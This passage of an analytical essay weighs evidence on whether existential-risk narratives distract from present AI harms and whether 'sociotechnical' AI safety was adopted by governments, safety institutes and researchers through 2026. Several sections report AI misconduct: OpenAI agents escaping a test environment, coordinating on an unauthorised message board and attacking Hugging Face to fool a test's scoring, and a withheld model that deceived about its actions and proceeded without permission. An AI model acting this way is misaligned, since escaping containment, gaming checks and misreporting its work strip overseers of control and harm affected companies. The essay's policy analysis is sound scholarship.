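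These counterexamples are well chosen, but they are only examples. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Swoboda and colleagues say there is no evidence of a causal link, but that is partly because researchers have measured so little. They also accept that some distraction is possible.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the claim. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned one group to read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite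 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment makes the test stricter.

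| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In that study, all groups thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

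The title is slightly stronger than the text, where Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing the study as showing that the distraction claim is untrue. But people can rate two dangers highly at once, whereas a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) correctly concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

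The evidence on institutions is thinner and more mixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers. Charitable funding suggests the opposite trend. In August 2023, just after the surge of publicity about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly sum almost quadrupled. Funding might have grown faster without the talk of extinction, though nobody has shown this.

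In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced sustained public mobilisation, whereas concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

### What happened to the urgency argument in 2026

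As late as July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* restated the essay's position on timing. It called generally intelligent AI "remote", said there was plenty of time to work on alignment, and urged policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent risks.

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its own models while testing their hacking abilities under reduced safeguards. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on separate tasks, had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).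 OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

This incident badly weakens the premise that runaway AI would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, a method already in wide use, and for several days they fitted the ordinary description of a rogue AI. They were still very far from causing extinction. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to pass a test by fooling the test's scoring system. They obtained limited private data, and OpenAI shut the activity down. Loss of control is therefore a present harm, but we can't infer from this incident how likely it is to become a fatal one.

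It also supports what the May essay and the editorial had said about institutions. A team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. Better alignment might have prevented the attack, but so might better communication within OpenAI.

In September OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Either fault could harm ordinary customers now and would be far more dangerous in a more powerful system, so there is little need to choose between present and future harms when dealing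 with faults like these. The choice remains for problems such as biased lending, which even a perfectly obedient model could cause.

OpenAI's decisions also bear on the argument about stopping alone. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that after the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. So a leading company can slow down by itself for a while, but this doesn't show whether it could do so for a year while rivals catch up.

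On 12 September Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI development. He argued in an essay that companies must improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (Isaac 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, *New York Times*). Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed. Days earlier, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel).

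The leaders' warnings are weaker evidence than the incident, because they come from interested parties, and a slowdown could suit companies that are already ahead. But the May essay had relied on the signatories' beliefs about timing, and three of the most prominent, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, now said that the danger required slower progress at once. That undercuts the essay's claim that the problem could wait, and makes the question of why they were still building more pressing. It does not affect the essay's complaint about power. OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and which model to withhold, and it asked the outside investigators to examine only seven days of the July events.

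## Has the call to widen AI safety been taken up?

Within a year of the editorial, official bodies in London and Washington were describing AI safety in terms much like Lazar and Nelson's, though it is harder to show that they got those terms from the editorial.

### Officials and the word "sociotechnical"

The word "sociotechnical" was already in use when the editorial appeared. Chen and Metcalf cite the editorial in a footnote alongside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had called AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature" in January 2023. Their examples of companies using the term include OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment team, published the week before the editorial. In their view, "sociotechnical" may be among the most misunderstood terms in AI policy. Even Nelson's own Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights left it undefined, and a cynic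 could say that some technologists use it to dismiss problems they don't want to be responsible for. What an institution tests and has the power to decide is therefore better evidence of whether it has taken up the call than its use of the word.

The clearest official agreement with Lazar and Nelson is in *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president. Its members included a co-founder of Anthropic, executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and the director of Data & Society. The committee warned that a narrow view of AI safety "will produce an incomplete view of safe AI systems", and cited a survey in which 86% of generative AI evaluations covered only a system's capabilities, not how people used it or how it affected society. It wanted the new US AI Safety Institute to cover simple automated decision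 systems as well as the most advanced models, and near-term as well as long-term risks. By the same reasoning, an institute that studied only bias would also be taking a narrow view.

NAIAC did not cite the editorial. It relied on two panels of experts, who included Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the May essay, and it quoted an argument he made with Sayash Kapoor that nobody can settle safety questions by looking at models alone. Data & Society later listed the editorial first and the committee's findings second on its reading list. The two texts clearly express similar views, but that doesn't show that one drew on the other.

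### Two safety institutes

The British taskforce that Lazar and Nelson mentioned became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave it the job of building "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding and governing advanced AI. Its early evaluations were to cover misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy. DSIT also suggested building platforms through which people could contribute to training models and assessing risks.

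The institute had a broad programme of study but very little power. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for decisions about releasing one, which companies would continue to make.

The programme soon narrowed. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as Fortune (2025) reported. Ian Hogarth, its chair, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government had kept the harms that people inflict deliberately with AI and dropped bias, which can result from lawful use. Criminals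 already commit several of the offences Kyle listed, so this was not simply a shift from present harms to future ones. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and no longer uses the word "sociotechnical".

In the United States, Nelson had a more direct connection with officials. In September 2024 the Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab, which she leads, hosted a listening session for the US AI Safety Institute. According to the Institute for Advanced Study (2024), academics and civil society leaders gave the agency's leaders and staff their views on benchmarks and risk assessment. The meeting is evidence that they had access to the agency, but not that their views changed any of its tests.

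The US institute also ran a consortium of more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines for measuring AI and making policy on it. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer, 2025) used the consortium as a case study of how sociotechnical researchers fare in government. Officials often urge such researchers to "translate" their findings into simpler language. The paper concluded that this is not enough, because influence depends on building relationships, and academics, policymakers and practitioners do not meet as equals. An article in Tech Policy Press said more bluntly that industry's dominance had had a chilling effect on a consortium meant to bring many interests and disciplines together. It also complained that the institute had changed course and that attention was moving away from well-documented harms such as discrimination. Three of the four researchers who wrote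 *Troubling translation* work at Data & Society, which wants governments to hire more people with this kind of expertise. But their diagnosis fits what happened in Britain, where a change in ministers' priorities was enough to remove bias from the agenda.

### More risks on the list, the same kind of remedy

In January 2025, 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio and including Nelson and Narayanan published the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned after the 2023 summit. A week later, Dobbe (2025) replied in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* from the standpoint of system safety, an engineering discipline that manages hazards across whole organisations, including their managers, operators and legal duties.

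Dobbe had little quarrel with the breadth of the report, which covered bias and loss of control as well as lost jobs, market concentration, privacy and the environment. He objected that it concentrated on technical ways of reducing these risks, even though it acknowledged that existing tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Dobbe thought better tests would not solve this, because safety depends on how people, software and organisations work together, so a reliable model can still be part of an unsafe operation. He also asked who had decided which risks belonged on the list, and how. He granted that the report recommended system safety approaches, but noted that this advice was missing from its executive summary.

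Some of the responsibility for the narrowing that Dobbe complained about lies with the governments that set the task. Before the writing began, DSIT announced that the report would summarise existing research and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The experts could therefore describe the concentration of the AI market but could not recommend breaking it up.

### What researchers publish

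*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examined what AI safety research had been about. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to eleven influential works, then screened 2,783 results down to 383.

The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, meaning data that contain errors or differ from the rest. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that directly addressed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that the common association of AI safety with extinction misrepresents the field.

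The review's result depends heavily on its search terms and sources. Searching for "robust" brings in work by engineers who want a classifier to cope with bad data and may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The review also leaves out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on rogue AI first appears. The search closed on 1 November 2023, less than four months after the editorial was published, so the review can hardly measure any response to it. The review does help test Lazar and Nelson's diagnosis. The peer-reviewed research was indeed technical, with new algorithms as the largest category, but it was mostly about the faults of ordinary systems.

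Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who works with whom. Starting with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled a paper pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way and linked those who had written together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one community.

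The 83.1% figure seems to leave out mixed authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' are with their own side. The three figures fit together exactly if they count only links in which each author is purely a safety or purely an ethics researcher. For every 100 links between the two sides, there would then be 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1%, would be within one side.

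Even so, the specialists co-author within their own groups more than chance would predict. If they chose partners at random, only about half of their links would stay inside a group. Five steps of co-authorship connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. There is much weaker evidence that a handful of people hold the two communities together. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities, but the figure is still 86.4% after random relabelling, so it mostly reflects how prolific authors connect everybody. Co-authorship also does not show who reads whom, since a safety researcher could learn a great deal from the ethics literature without writing a paper with an ethicist.

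For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, many from company laboratories. A language model rated each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously it discusses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it brings the two fields' concerns together). They called a paper "disengaged" if it scored below 3 on both, and 95.4% did. The remaining 163 papers divide as follows.

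| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Safety papers were more likely than ethics papers to borrow from the other field and less likely to attack it. Among the papers that bridged the two fields, 13 of the 38 by safety researchers discussed public oversight, such as independent audits and incident reporting, compared with 1 of the 21 by ethics researchers.

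Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their ratings can't detect a refusal. Someone who trains a simulated robot to avoid walls may have no reason to mention AI ethics. Papers that cite the other field only in passing also count as disengaged, and 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers refer to the other field in some way. They don't compare these fields with other neighbouring disciplines, so nobody can tell whether 95.4% is unusual. The ratings are also uncertain, because the researchers' agreement with the model was modest when they rated 272 papers themselves. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings.

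Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cautiously suggest that the editorial had some influence. They write that the larger share of coexistence among safety papers "may be a reflection" of calls for a more sociotechnical approach, and cite Lazar and Nelson with two other works. The success would be limited, because these papers raise ethical topics without much discussion of what ethicists have argued about them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that it is still unclear what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice.

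The closest study to a before-and-after comparison is Serena Oduro and Mírian Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. But the share that mentioned any harm to people or social groups barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25. Among ethics papers, the share was 77.8% over the whole period. Only about 1% of safety papers studied people, and 8 of 2,182 mentioned race.

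Some of this follows from Silva and Oduro's definition, which reserved "safety" mainly for work on highly capable systems and put most research on social bias under ethics. If a researcher had responded to the editorial by studying bias in chatbots, that work would usually have been counted as ethics. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because leading companies use it in their own safety rules. On that definition, the conferences show no sign of the widening that Lazar and Nelson wanted. They also included little work on the subjects of the public warnings, since only 28 safety papers dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

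### Who sets the terms in 2026?

Those company rules define when a model has become dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Silva and Oduro point out that companies write them internally, without public deliberation. Most have thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but none for discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA is an exception. Under its rules, "unlawful discrimination at scale" triggers a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee, so other companies could choose to cover discrimination too.

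Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that people wrongly treat risk as an objective property of a model, when someone always decides what to name and measure. In their view, talk of "mitigations" and "safeguards" then puts technical fixes ahead of rights and remedies. They don't think government intervention is enough to correct this. In June 2026, US officials feared that users could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, and use it for hacking. They issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend access. The government gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic then published its own scale for rating such failures. Domino and Weedon also note that outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack treated governance as beyond their scope, even as they described human decisions that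 had contributed to it. This criticism explains how a thorough expert inquiry can still leave nobody accountable, though the technical work is still needed, since somebody had to find out whether Fable 5's safeguards could fail.

Recent proposals would distribute power in very different ways. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) goes further. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Lazar and his co-authors had voiced much the same suspicion about company leaders in the May essay. However,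 the government could also use the power to block training against Amodei's own company, Anthropic.

OpenAI's proposal leaves more to the companies. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggest measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. These technical objections are serious, but whoever chooses the measure also helps decide how powerful a system everyone else must live with, and this exchange was between two companies.

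Companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump in September 2026. Six of them have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors may well find problems that insiders miss, though they will be working for the companies they inspect.

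Only the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) makes public support a condition of going ahead. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This is close to the May essay's demand for a democratic majority, though the statement came from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The statement does not specify how to measure public support, or whether people in one country could consent on behalf of everyone else.
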